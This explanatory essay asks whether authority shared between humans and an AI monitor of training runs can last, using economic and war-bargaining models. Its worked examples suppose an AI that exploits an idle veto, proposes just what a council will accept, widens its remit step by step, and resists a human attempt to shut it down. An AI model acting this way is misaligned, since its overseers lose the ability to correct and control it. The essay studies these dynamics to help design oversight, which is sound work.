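# Can authority shared between humans and AI last? The stability of partial delegation

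## What mixed authority means and when it counts as stable

Mixed authority is an arrangement in which an AI system may make some decisions itself, but humans can block or reverse them. It falls between arrangements in which humans decide everything that matters and those in which the AI does. Some plans for the transition to very capable AI would give AI systems stabilizing powers, meaning powers to prevent a catastrophe or a conflict, while humans keep a veto. No government has run such an arrangement at the proposed scale, so evidence on whether it can last comes from formal models, tests of current AI systems, experiments on people who supervise machines, and the record of human institutions with vetoes.

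One motive for such plans is distrust between states. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) gives the example of the United States and China. Both might want to escape an arms race by promising to respect each other's sovereignty, but neither can trust the other's leaders to keep the promise. He argues that AIs trained for the purpose could keep it for them.

### An AI that may suspend training runs

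Suppose a group of states signs an agreement limiting the development of new AI models. An AI system monitors every large computing cluster on their territory. If it judges that a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) breaks the agreement, it may suspend the run immediately. A council of human delegates then has 72 hours to cancel the suspension; otherwise the suspension stands. The council must also approve any new power for the AI, so the AI cannot start seizing chips just because it has concluded that seizures would help.

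The example is invented, but its parts resemble existing proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in which human institutions do this work. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. For scale, Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

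Such proposals already include AI systems as inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that future systems could review code for compliance without leaking sensitive information. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* mentions AIs that watch for violations and transmit a single bit, compliant or not. The AI in the invented example also acts on what it finds.

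That step forces the drafters to say who decides what, which even plans with good monitoring can leave open. Plan A, a US–China deal that Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose, would leave regulation of AI companies to national governments, and each government could check on the others, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* grants that the plan has a lot of detail on making computing visible to governments but objects that it has "No Actual Decision Procedures".

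A decision procedure has to settle the AI's remit and the fallback. The remit is the set of decisions and actions the AI may take on its own, which here are monitoring clusters and suspending runs. The fallback is what happens if someone vetoes a proposal or cooperation ends. If the council cancels a suspension, the run resumes. If it refuses a new power, the old remit stays. If the agreement collapses, the monitoring stops and each state governs its own clusters again. Plan A has a harsher fallback for collapse, in which computing capacity built since the deal is destroyed, for instance through kill switches the rival controls. The fallback for collapse determines how much each side loses by leaving the agreement.

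The AI's independence also varies from one decision to the next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for governing software agents, separates permission to take part in an action from permission to proceed alone. At level A1, an agent may only analyze and propose; at A2, it acts after a human approves; at A3, it acts by itself inside a "bounded authority envelope". The monitoring AI is at A3 for suspensions and at A1 for changes to its own remit, so if nobody reviews its decisions, its suspensions stay in force but its requests for new powers have no effect.

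### Formal and real authority

These rules set who has the right to decide, but a different party may make the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economics paper about firms, calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In its example of a company, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp projects that the divisions send up.

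In their account, the gap comes from differences in information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she will refrain if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly similar things, because she would risk picking something worse. Real authority then passes to the subordinate even though no rule has changed. Overload and urgency have the same effect, and the council in the example could easily face both. It might have a dozen suspensions in a week, each with a vast technical file and a 72-hour deadline.

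Formal authority can be divided by subject. Aghion and Tirole point out that company directors hold wide powers while shareholders keep the right to decide a few fundamental matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter. In the example, the AI similarly decides routine suspensions, while humans decide changes to its powers.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes two kinds of handoff to AIs. In a trust handoff, humans put AIs in a position to do decisive harm and trust them not to. In a decision handoff, AIs make the decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves each one.

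His picture of a decision handoff is a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, so he would prevail if he objected. But an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbor or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. The corresponding moment in one of the endings of *AI 2027* comes in July 2028, when a group of superintelligent systems negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart and the human Oversight Committee doesn't object. Whenever the committee had objected to something before, the AI had patiently explained why the humans were wrong and they had come to agree, so the objections had only wasted time.

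In the computing-cluster example, the two handoffs can differ in size. An AI that can stop any large training run in two rival countries might cripple one side's program just before a war, or let a forbidden run pass unreported. Whether it could get away with this depends much more on how capable it is and how well others watch it than on the wording of its remit. So a narrow remit can involve a large trust handoff, and that handoff grows each time a more capable version takes over the same job, even without a vote on new powers. If the council still examines every suspension carefully, though, it has handed off few decisions.

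Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine the reverse combination, in which AIs make all the important decisions but are watched so closely that they could not seize power if they tried. He expects people to trust AIs first and hand over decisions later, and he guesses that the people in charge will extend trust too early and hand over decisions too late.

Onni, a commenter under the post, called both notions slippery and "unfalsifiable". Kokotajlo had written that humanity might ideally avoid a trust handoff forever by having AIs watch one another. But he also described the mildest trust handoff as a system of diverse AIs watching one another, which could fail only if all of them colluded. Onni asked whether such a system counts as a trust handoff. By the same reasoning, ordinary societies would be full of trust handoffs, since a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet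 people don't normally say the shareholders have handed off trust to the staff. Onni also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like "I'm handing off trust now".

Kokotajlo replied that he did not think the concepts were unfalsifiable, though he agreed it would be nice if they were easier to measure. The post had already called both handoffs "spectra rather than binaries" and used binary wording only for convenience. He liked the analogy with employees, said he was now somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms, and asked for better ones. Onni then narrowed the objection, arguing that without a line between handoff and no handoff, nobody can show that a forecast of "trust handoff" by some date was wrong. Onni suggested describing the amount of oversight instead, along with how far power is concentrated in one AI.

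The narrowed charge seems right about dated forecasts, but it matters less for stability, because one can compare an arrangement with itself five years earlier without settling where a handoff begins. *Handoff* (2026), a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, lists several scales for comparison, including which decisions the AIs make, how much scrutiny humans still apply and how easily humans could reverse course. Greenblatt and Stastny (2026), in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, also treat deference to AI as a matter of degree, and add that humans may defer fully on some tasks while keeping control on others. Kokotajlo's vizier also provides a usable test of real authority. If replacing half the council with more lenient members changes the pattern of suspensions, the council has some real authority over suspensions. If nothing changes, it probably has little.

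### When the arrangement is stable

Mixed authority is stable over a stated period and range of AI capability if real authority stays divided between humans and the AI and if the arrangement recovers from errors and crises.

The period matters because the plans need to work for very different lengths of time. Scher and colleagues think their halt might have to last for decades, and six months of a functioning council is little evidence that it could last that long. Capability matters at least as much. A council that works when its engineers can check the monitor's reasoning step by step may fail when the monitor is more capable than they are. The supervised models would also become more capable. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed computation threshold permits stronger models every year.

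The division of authority need not be equal or fixed. The council could widen the AI's remit in the second year and narrow it in the fifth, and the arrangement would remain stable as long as each side still made some important decisions. Recovery is the harder requirement. Suppose the AI wrongly suspends a harmless medical project. If the council cancels the suspension, engineers correct the fault and both sides keep their powers, the arrangement has recovered. Or suppose inspectors find a secret cluster, and the council lets the AI cut electricity to unregistered sites for thirty days. The arrangement recovers if that power lapses on day thirty. If the council instead renews it every month for years, the division of authority has shifted because of the crisis.

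An arrangement can remain formally in place after one side has lost its authority in practice. A comment under Cleo Nardo's *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) describes how this might happen without anyone intending it. People who review an AI's proposals are judging someone else's solution, so they get no practice in generating options or carrying a decision through under pressure. The commenter argues that their judgment came from this practice. Their reviews may still sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. The commenter offers no data, but the argument implies that an observer would have to check whether the council could still do the monitor's job, or at least catch it in a mistake. The AI can also lose its authority in practice, for example if it keeps its formal power to suspend but a government quietly tells cluster operators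 to ignore it.

Whether the arrangement lasts is also a separate question from whether it should. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues for handing decisions to philosophically reflective AIs because they are likelier than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. On that view, a durable human veto could do harm. Greenblatt and Stastny think partial deference could come first, followed by full deference on managing AI risk once the AIs are good enough, but they want humans to keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how Earth should be governed. Kokotajlo gives a reason for caution even about honest and obedient AIs. A nonprofit's board may trust a candidate for chief executive never to deceive it and still decline to hire her, because her values or appetite for risk would lead the organization in a direction the board does not want. A short-lived arrangement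 may also be a success if its makers wanted it only for a dangerous decade.

### Four ways out of the middle

Mixed authority can break down in four ways, which would look like this in the example:

- The AI's remit grows: the council approves one new power after another, or lets "suspending a run" come to include shutting down whole clusters.
- The veto falls idle: year after year the 72 hours run out on every suspension, and the council cancels none.
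- The two sides deadlock: training methods change, the council and the AI each reject the other's proposed revision of the monitoring rules, and the outdated rules stay in force.
- Humans take authority back: after a disputed suspension the council revokes the AI's power to suspend, or a government reconnects its cluster and dares the others to object.

Deadlock counts as a way out of mixed authority, though it may look like stability because both sides keep their powers. The two sides cannot fix errors in an arrangement they cannot change. Under fixed rules, the AI's real authority may also shrink to nothing as developers learn to train models in ways the rules do not cover.

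An AI may also return authority to humans on its own initiative, which Nardo calls handback. Nardo gives several reasons this might happen. For example, the AIs may have finished a limited task, or they may find that they cannot go further without becoming so capable that they wouldn't know how to make themselves trustworthy. Nardo concludes that humans should not dismantle their decision-making institutions in the meantime.

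The idle veto is the hardest of the four to diagnose, because a council that never cancels a suspension may still be powerful if the AI avoids every suspension it expects the council to cancel. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which classifies agents by the user's role, lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for systems in which the user mainly approves. To distinguish an idle veto from a powerful one, someone would have to change the council's views and see whether the AI's behavior changes, or add a few plainly wrong suspensions to the council's files and see whether it cancels them.

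## Economic models of delegation and veto

Economists have modeled unused vetoes in firms, legislatures and school districts, including some that have lost their force and others that still restrain the proposer. The models also show when shared authority shifts toward one party holding all of it, and their conditions are specific enough to compare with a plan for sharing authority with an AI.

### How a superior loses real authority without giving any away

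Aghion and Tirole model their distinction between formal and real authority with two people. A principal (the superior) and an agent (her subordinate) must choose one of several projects that look alike at first, or choose none. The principal's favorite project would give her a profit of B. The agent's favorite may be different, and would give her on average only a fraction α of B, where α measures how well their interests agree. Some projects are so bad that neither person would choose a project without knowing more about it.

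The principal and the agent each try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks her favorite. If she fails and he succeeds, he recommends his favorite and she approves it, because her expected payoff from it, αB, is better than nothing and a blind choice would be worse. The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e.

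In the computing-cluster example, the council is the principal and the monitoring AI is the agent. Suppose the AI can work out the best response to a suspicious training run in 90 percent of cases, and the council can do so in 60 percent. The AI then has real authority in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 percent of cases. Over the years, the technical files get longer and the models less familiar, until the council can work out the best response in only 5 percent of cases. The AI's real authority rises to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 percent of cases, even though nobody has amended the agreement and the council may still cancel any suspension.

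How much the council loses from this depends on α. Leaving aside the cost of its own work, its expected profit is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If B is 100, the fall in E lowers that profit from about 92 to 82 when α is 0.9, and from 78 to 48 when α is 0.5. Losing real authority to an AI with nearly the same aims therefore reduces the council's profit only modestly, and a council with other work to do might reasonably accept that.

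The model also explains why E would fall. The principal's gain from a little more effort is proportional to (1 − αe)B, so she studies less when the agent is more capable or shares more of her aims. That quantity is 60 when e is 0.5 and α is 0.8, and about 6 when e is 0.99 and α is 0.95. A council supervising the second AI therefore gains about a tenth as much from reading more of the files. The agent's reward for effort is proportional to (1 − E)b, where b is his benefit from his favorite project, so he works harder as she interferes less, which gives her still less reason to check. The principal in the model knows α, but a real council would have to estimate it, and a council that has stopped checking collects little evidence on whether the AI still shares its aims.

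Aghion and Tirole also derive the effects of overload and urgency. When a superior has many subordinates, every hour she spends on one makes it harder to attend to the rest. They find that a profit-maximizing firm will always give her more subordinates than she can supervise comfortably, because an overloaded boss can't meddle and her staff know it. When a decision is urgent, she approves the project without looking at it if α is high enough, and otherwise she looks more briefly the sooner the opportunity expires. An agent with a project the superior would dislike may therefore gain by submitting it late, although a late submission might itself arouse suspicion.

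The council in the example reviews suspensions after they take effect, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The principal can stop what the agent has started, but only at some loss to itself. Suppose cancelling a suspension takes 3 units of the council's effort and political goodwill, and a wrongly suspended run is worth either 1 or 10 units to it. The council will cancel the suspension if the run is worth 10 and let it stand if the run is worth 1, even when it knows the AI was wrong. This gives the AI more real authority than a rule of prior approval would, while the council keeps control of the large mistakes. If cancelling takes more than 10 units, the council will let every suspension stand and lose control of the large mistakes too.

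Even a principal who cannot judge a project may benefit from her right to refuse it. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which one of the plausible projects would harm her. If the agent can prove facts about the projects, she can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. Similarly, a council that could never find the best response to a suspicious run might still demand proof that a suspension doesn't single out one country. The council would need evidence it can verify, so the AI's assurance would not be enough.

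The AI might not want to supply more than the minimum. In the model, a subordinate gains from a better-informed boss only if the share of his benefit that he keeps under her favorite project is greater than e, the probability that he finds the answer himself. If he finds it 99 percent of the time, he would have to keep more than 99 percent of his benefit. So a very capable AI that cares at all about which option the council picks has little to gain from helping the council pick for itself.

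### A veto that nobody uses

How often a superior overrules her subordinates is a poor measure of their real authority. Aghion and Tirole warn that one must correct for self-censorship, since an agent may not propose his favorite project if he knows his superior will reject it. This self-censorship is the central result in models of vetoes.

The original model comes from school finance. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. The paper calls the officials the agenda setter and assumes they want the largest budget that will pass. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives a simpler version with one proposer and one veto holder, who both know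 what the other wants.

The possible remits for the monitoring AI can be represented as points on a line, with wider remits further to the right. The council's ideal is 4 and the AI's is 10, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. The AI proposes a remit, which the council accepts or vetoes. A veto leaves the fallback in force, so the council will accept anything at least as close to 4 as the fallback is. In general, if the fallback q is below the veto holder's ideal p, the veto holder accepts everything from q to 2p − q.

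With a fallback of 0, the council accepts anything up to 8, so the AI proposes 8. The council is 4 units from its ideal either way and lets the proposal pass. (The model assumes that a veto holder who is indifferent accepts.) No veto occurs, yet without the council's right to veto the AI would have taken 10. Other fallbacks give other results:

| Fallback | What the council would accept | Outcome |
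|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 to 12 | 10 |
| −2 | −2 to 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 6 (no change) |

The council never uses its veto in any row, but Cameron and McCarty conclude that nobody can infer the extent of veto power from how often vetoes occur. One can detect that power by changing the council's ideal and checking whether the AI's proposal changes. If the ideal moves from 4 to 3 while the fallback is 0, the AI's best proposal drops from 8 to 6, so the unused veto was already constraining the AI. With a fallback of −4, the same change has no effect, because a council with an ideal of 3 would still accept 10.

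#### When the fallback gets worse

A negative number on this line stands for a result that the council likes less than having no AI monitor, so the remit itself need not be negative. Let 0 be a return to human inspectors. If the council has since dismissed its inspectors and let their equipment decay, a veto would leave the clusters unwatched, and the fallback might be −2. The AI then gets 10, the same as if the council had no veto. This gives a formal reason for Nardo's advice to keep human institutions in working order after a handoff. Even in years when nobody uses them, those institutions determine which proposals the council can refuse without ending up worse off.

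Fallbacks that hurt everyone have the same effect. If refusing one of the AI's proposals could set off a collapse as destructive as Plan A's, the council would accept nearly anything. The AI might dislike the collapse just as much, but only the council has to choose between the proposal and the fallback. Refusing a proposal should therefore leave the old remit in place, and the harsh fallback should apply only to actual withdrawal.

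Oregon provides some evidence for the effect. Before 1987, the fallback if voters rejected a school district's budget was often zero or very low spending. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's nominal spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat to get large budgets approved. The evidence covers one state and one kind of decision, but the change in the law makes it a fairly direct test of the mechanism.

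Romer and Rosenthal conclude from their model that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, a result they call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". As the table shows, giving the AI a permanent remit of 2 that needs no approval raises the fallback from 0 to 2 and lowers the outcome from 8 to 6. A council that depends on the monitor gets a worse bargain if all of the AI's powers expire unless renewed, because each renewal is then a choice between the AI's terms and no monitor at all.

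#### Predicting the veto, and making repeated offers

Cameron and McCarty explain why presidents veto bills in practice by dropping the assumption that the proposer knows what the veto holder wants. Suppose the fallback is 0, the AI's ideal is 10, and the AI doesn't know whether the council's ideal is 3 or 4. In either case, the council would accept a proposal of 6, which is 4 units from the AI's ideal. A proposal of 8 is only 2 units away, but a council with an ideal of 3 would veto it, leaving the AI with the fallback, 10 units from its ideal. Proposing 8 is better for the AI only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the council's ideal is 4.

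An AI that is 50 percent sure the council will accept 8 will play safe and propose 6. One that is 90 percent sure will propose 8 and expect a veto one time in ten. One that knows what the council will accept is never vetoed and concedes only as much as it must. The council benefits from the AI's uncertainty, and would lose that benefit as the AI got better at predicting the council's decisions. Fewer vetoes might therefore mean that the AI has learned exactly how much the council will accept.

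Cameron and McCarty report a result by the political scientist David Primo showing that when both sides know each other's preferences, even a patient council can't do better by vetoing the first few proposals and waiting for a concession. The proposer makes the same offer however many rounds there are and however patient the two sides are. If the council would accept 8 in the last round, it gains nothing by holding out in the round before. In an endless game, the only punishment available to either side is leaving the fallback in place, which each could already do.

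The council would do better if it shared the power to make proposals. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to its monopoly on proposals. If the council could amend a proposal before voting on it, and the AI couldn't block the amendment, the council would change 8 to 4. Plans that guarantee a human veto often don't specify who drafts the proposals humans vote on. If the AI has sole control over them, the outcome in this model is 8 instead of the council's preferred 4.

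Being the only one who can make proposals benefits the AI even more when it faces a group and can make a new proposal after each one passes. Suppose three delegates each control 10 units of computing capacity and decide by majority vote. The AI proposes that the first two get 12 each, the third gets nothing, and the AI allocates the remaining 6. The first two vote for it. The AI next proposes 13 for the first delegate, nothing for the second and 1 for the third, and the first and third vote for it. Then it proposes nothing for the first, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. The second and third vote for it, and the AI now allocates 27 of the 30 units.

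These delegates look only at the next step, but *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for voters who anticipate later proposals. If the setter cannot promise to stop making proposals, she gets her favorite outcome from any starting point in a wide class of problems, including ones about dividing resources. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, because any delegate could insist on the original division, but it would also make deadlock more likely.

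### Deadlock as a formal result

In the last row of the table, the fallback is 6. The AI wants a wider remit and the council wants a narrower one, so any change that benefits one makes the other worse off. Romer and Rosenthal prove an equivalent result for school budgets. If the fallback is at or above the median voter's ideal, no larger budget can win a majority, and the officials would never propose a smaller one.

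The same deadlock occurs whenever the fallback lies between the two ideals, here from 4 to 10. Deadlock is rarer when the AI's aims are closer to the council's. If the AI's ideal were 5, only fallbacks between 4 and 5 would cause deadlock, and both sides would prefer 5 to a fallback of 6.

Deadlock also requires that the council cannot narrow the remit by itself. If it can, it will cut the remit from 6 to 4 whether or not the AI agrees. Drafters have to choose between a remit that changes only by agreement, which may become obsolete, and one that humans can cut at will, which may not last long enough for anyone to rely on it.

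A crisis can end a deadlock in a way that is hard to undo. Say the remit is stuck at 6 when inspectors discover a secret cluster. The alarmed council's ideal jumps to 9, so it will accept anything from 6 to 12, and the AI proposes 10. A year later the alarm has passed and the council's ideal is back at 4. But the remit stays at 10, because that is now the fallback and the AI has no reason to propose anything lower. A clause that made the added powers expire would reverse the increase, provided the remit returned to 6. If it fell to 0 instead, the council would have to choose between the AI's terms and no monitor.

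The setter in these models accepts a rejection. In *Personal Power Dynamics in Bargaining*, Bowen, Hwang and Krasa let her respond to one by trying to impose her ideal outcome, with a chance of success that depends on her power. Both sides learn about that power as gridlock persists. They reach compromises when the setter seems moderately powerful and get stuck when she seems very strong or very weak. Some doubt about who would win a confrontation may therefore help keep the two sides bargaining.

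### When the reward for good decisions is more control

Humans might also expand an AI's remit to reward it for good decisions. *The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014, preliminary draft) studies a firm's owner who cannot pay an employee for good decisions and promises him future control instead. Each period she either makes a safe choice herself, which gives each of them a payoff of *a*, or lets him choose. If she delegates, he can always pick his own favorite project, which gives him *B* and her *b*. With probability *p*, the owner's favorite is also available, and it gives her *B* and him *b*, where *B* > *a* > *b*.

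Only the employee sees whether the employer's favorite option is available, so if he picks his own favorite, she can't tell whether he betrayed her or had no alternative.

Let B = 3, a = 2, b = 1 and p = 0.8. While the employee cooperates, the owner averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 per period, more than the 2 she gets from the safe choice. But each time he picks her favorite instead of his own, he gets 1 instead of 3. To make up for that loss, picking her favorite must raise the present value of his future payoffs by at least 2 compared with picking his own. So the owner improves his prospects of control when he picks her favorite and reduces them when he doesn't, even if he was honest and merely unlucky.

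The tally cannot rise forever, because the most she can promise is to let him take his own favorite in every period from then on, which gives her 1 a period. If the tally falls far enough, she either makes all the choices herself, which gives her 2 a period, or ends the relationship, which leaves both with nothing. Li and colleagues show that the owner does best by postponing these rewards and punishments as long as possible and then making them permanent. The firm's performance declines even after a run of good decisions, because she then has to honor her promises.

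Which punishment she uses depends on the numbers, and with the ones above, centralization alone wouldn't work. An employee who always took his own favorite would get 3 until she centralized and 2 afterwards, so he could always average at least 2. The two payoffs add up to 4 in every period, so the owner could average at most 2, which she could get by making every decision herself from the start. The arrangement is worthwhile in this case only because she can also threaten to end the relationship.

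The published version, *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017), changes both the model and the list of endings. The default choice now pays both sides nothing. In the online appendix, Li and colleagues prove that the relationship settles permanently into one of three states. The agent may always get his way, the principal may always impose the default, or the parties may practice "restricted empowerment". In that last state, they carry out the principal's favorite whenever the agent reports that it is available, and otherwise the default. With B = 3, b = 1 and p = 0.8, the principal again gets 2.6 early on, and later 1, 0 or 2.4. (These numbers violate the published assumption that b is greater than pB, but the appendix gives an alternative condition that covers cases like this one if both sides care enough about the future.)

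The additional ending matters for mixed authority because restricted empowerment is itself a lasting division of authority. The principal sets the rule, the agent's knowledge still determines when it applies, and at 2.4 she loses little compared with the early years. In the cluster example, the AI could suspend only the kinds of runs the council had defined in advance, and would otherwise do nothing. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017), a business school article about the research, describes the endings as full or zero discretion, which fits the draft better than the published proof.

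Kellogg Insight illustrates the first ending with Sears, the American retailer, which kept its mail-order catalog division going for years after analysts had said it was losing money. The division had earned its autonomy when the catalog brought in much of the company's revenue, and by the early 1990s the leadership could no longer overrule it. Michael Powell, a co-author, argues against solving the problem by breaking the promise of autonomy, because employees who see a promise broken have no further reason to consider the firm's interests, or even to stay.

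The drift toward an extreme happens only if the owner can't see which projects are available and can't pay the employee. The 2014 draft shows that removing either condition stops it. If she can see the projects, she delegates for as long as he picks her favorite whenever it is available, and walks out if he ever fails to. He never fails, bad luck no longer counts against him, and she gets 2.6 indefinitely. If she can pay him instead, a bonus of 2 for picking her favorite gives him 1 + 2 = 3, the same as he would get from his own, so she doesn't need to promise him control. In the draft's version, he also pays her 3 in advance each period for the position. Both solutions require the two sides to be patient enough. If they aren't, she does best to make every decision herself.

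### Which assumptions about employees carry over to AI

The gap in knowledge between superior and subordinate is the assumption that carries over most easily to AI, and it would probably be larger with an advanced AI than in any firm. The conclusion that an uninformed council follows an informed AI holds even if the AI doesn't want power. The agenda-setter model adds only the assumption that the AI's proposals lean consistently in one direction. This lean could come from the AI's own aims, a fault in its training, or a developer who profits when the AI's remit grows.

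Aghion and Tirole's main argument for handing over formal authority applies less well to AI. They argue that people put less effort into proposals when the boss may overrule them. An AI's diligence depends largely on its training, and it might work just as hard for a council that cancels half of its suspensions. If so, humans could overrule an AI more often than a good manager would overrule employees. They would sometimes lose the benefit of the AI's better judgment, but they wouldn't reduce its effort.

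The humans' effort is then in doubt. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give a decision either to an AI or to a human agent. The AI's choice is closer to what the principal wants, but the human has to be motivated to learn what the options are worth. When the principal needs that effort, she is more likely to let the human decide and to invest less in making the AI reliable. Likewise, if the council has nothing left to decide, its members have little reason to keep learning, and E falls further. Leaving some real decisions to humans may be worth a few mistakes if it keeps them able to catch larger ones.

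Rewarding an agent with future control makes sense when the agent is an employee who wants that control and could leave. Humans can retrain an AI instead of rewarding it. They may also be able to rerun it on the same case, or have a second system search for options it failed to report, and either would make its options easier to observe. It is unclear how a promise to an AI would bind anyone. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that even in firms the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. Employees who lose informal authority can resign or stop trying. If an AI can do neither, permanent delegation is only a policy that humans may reverse. If it can withhold effort, or if humans have come to depend on it, the promise becomes somewhat more credible.

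An AI's remit may still grow with its record for a reason outside this model. In the model, the owner knows the employee's aims from the start, so his good choices teach her nothing about them. A council would be unsure of the AI's aims and might widen the AI's remit because its record seemed reassuring. The council could stop widening the remit at any point, since it owes the AI nothing. The risk is that the record comes from easy cases.

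Humans also value control for its own sake, which makes them less willing to delegate. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, model managers who get a private benefit from making decisions themselves, and so keep decisions even when a subordinate knows better. They cite experiments in which people valued the right to decide at an average of 17 percent of the money at stake, beyond any effect on the result. In another experiment, participants gave up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to control their own payoff. In the model, hoarding tends to be worst at the top, partly because the top manager expects the middle manager to pass the decision further down, to someone whose aims are further from hers. A council that expects its AI to delegate work to other systems would have the same worry. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal gives way whenever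 she is uninformed, so the model may overstate how readily a human council would yield.

Firms also operate under courts, which could not enforce an agreement between rival states and a very capable AI. *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations* (Ferreira and Li, 2024) studies organizations that must enforce all their own rules. Members are tempted to shirk, and one or more of them can hold the power to punish, which the model calls a whip. If two members have whips, discipline collapses because neither dares to punish when the other can retaliate. Taking turns also fails, because the holder works hard only if her future is valuable enough, and the organization cannot promise that much to every future holder. The most efficient arrangement leaves the whip with the same member forever.

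That result seems to count against an arrangement in which the AI can suspend a state's training runs and the states can revoke the AI's powers, though efficiency in this model means getting the most work out of the members. People who draft a safety agreement may be glad that each side hesitates to punish the other, and may accept some lost output in return. The model also assumes that the manager must be paid to make an effort, which again may not be true of an AI.

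In Ferreira and Li's model, the weaker side still has some leverage, because the powerful member has so much to lose if the organization breaks up that the others can discipline her by threatening to leave. For humans facing a powerful AI, the value of that threat depends on what they can fall back on. A council, for example, can credibly threaten to leave only if it still has its own inspectors to go back to.

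## Bargaining models in which the AI's power grows

A council with its own inspectors has leverage over the monitoring AI, meaning something it can withhold from the AI or make the AI lose. Most models of delegation and veto keep each side's leverage fixed during bargaining. An AI's leverage would probably grow as more capable versions replace old ones and people come to depend on them. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states, when one country's army or economy outgrows another's. They find that growing power can destroy an arrangement both sides would like to keep.

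### Promises that a growing power cannot make

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two states may agree on how strong each is and know exactly what the other wants, yet still fail to settle because one would later have a reason to break the deal and no higher authority could stop it.

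This happens most clearly when one side is getting stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) restates Fearon's model of that case, which can be applied to humans and an AI with some invented numbers. Suppose authority over the computing clusters is worth 100 a year. In a confrontation, humans try to shut the AI down and it resists. The winner gets all the authority, but the damage permanently reduces its value to 80 a year. Today the AI would win with probability 0.3, so a confrontation is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 a year to the AI and 0.7 × 80 = 56 to the humans. Both would prefer a permanent split of 60 for the humans and 40 for the AI.

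Next year the AI's chance of winning will rise to 0.7. It could then expect 56 from fighting and would no longer accept 40, so the humans could keep at most 44. Humans who care enough about the long run will therefore fight now, when they can expect 56. The AI would promise today to stick to 40, because it can expect only 24 from a fight now, but nothing would force it to keep that promise a year later.

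Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the rising side's gain in power is larger than the surplus from peace. In the example, the AI's expected payoff from fighting rises by 32, which is more than the surplus of 20. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.5 instead, the gain would be 16, and the humans would keep the peace because they could still hold on to as much as 60.

The speed of the change also matters. Suppose the AI's chance rises by two percentage points a year, and humans value next year's benefits 10 percent less than this year's. Waiting is then as good for the humans as fighting if they keep about 70 this year, and the AI is able to give them that much. The same is true the next year, with a slightly smaller amount. After twenty years the AI's chance is 0.7, and the humans are in a position they would have fought to avoid if it had come all at once.

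The two sides could also bargain over the growth of the AI's power. A limit on the computing power available to the next version of the monitor is easier to check than a promise that the next version will be generous. But the AI may not control how fast it improves. If developers in rival countries do, the limit has to bind them too.

### How one side can lose everything without a fight

In that example, the AI's power grows whatever the two sides agree. An agreement can also increase one side's power, as when a state gains territory and raises soldiers there. Similarly, an AI given the right to inspect clusters might learn how to disable them. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem with two states bargaining over territory. Each period, one state announces a new division of the territory, and the other accepts it or goes to war.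 The first state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period.

In Fearon's model, the AI corresponds to the state that makes demands, the council to the state that answers them, and the territory to the set of decisions they share. In the simplest version, the AI's chance of winning a confrontation equals its share of the decisions. Fearon shows that the AI does best by demanding an additional share of c(1 − δ)² each year, where c is the council's loss from a confrontation and δ is the discount factor, the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. If that loss equals the value of one year of full authority (c = 1) and δ is 0.9, the AI gains 1 percent of all decisions each year. An AI that starts with half of the decisions has all of them after fifty years.

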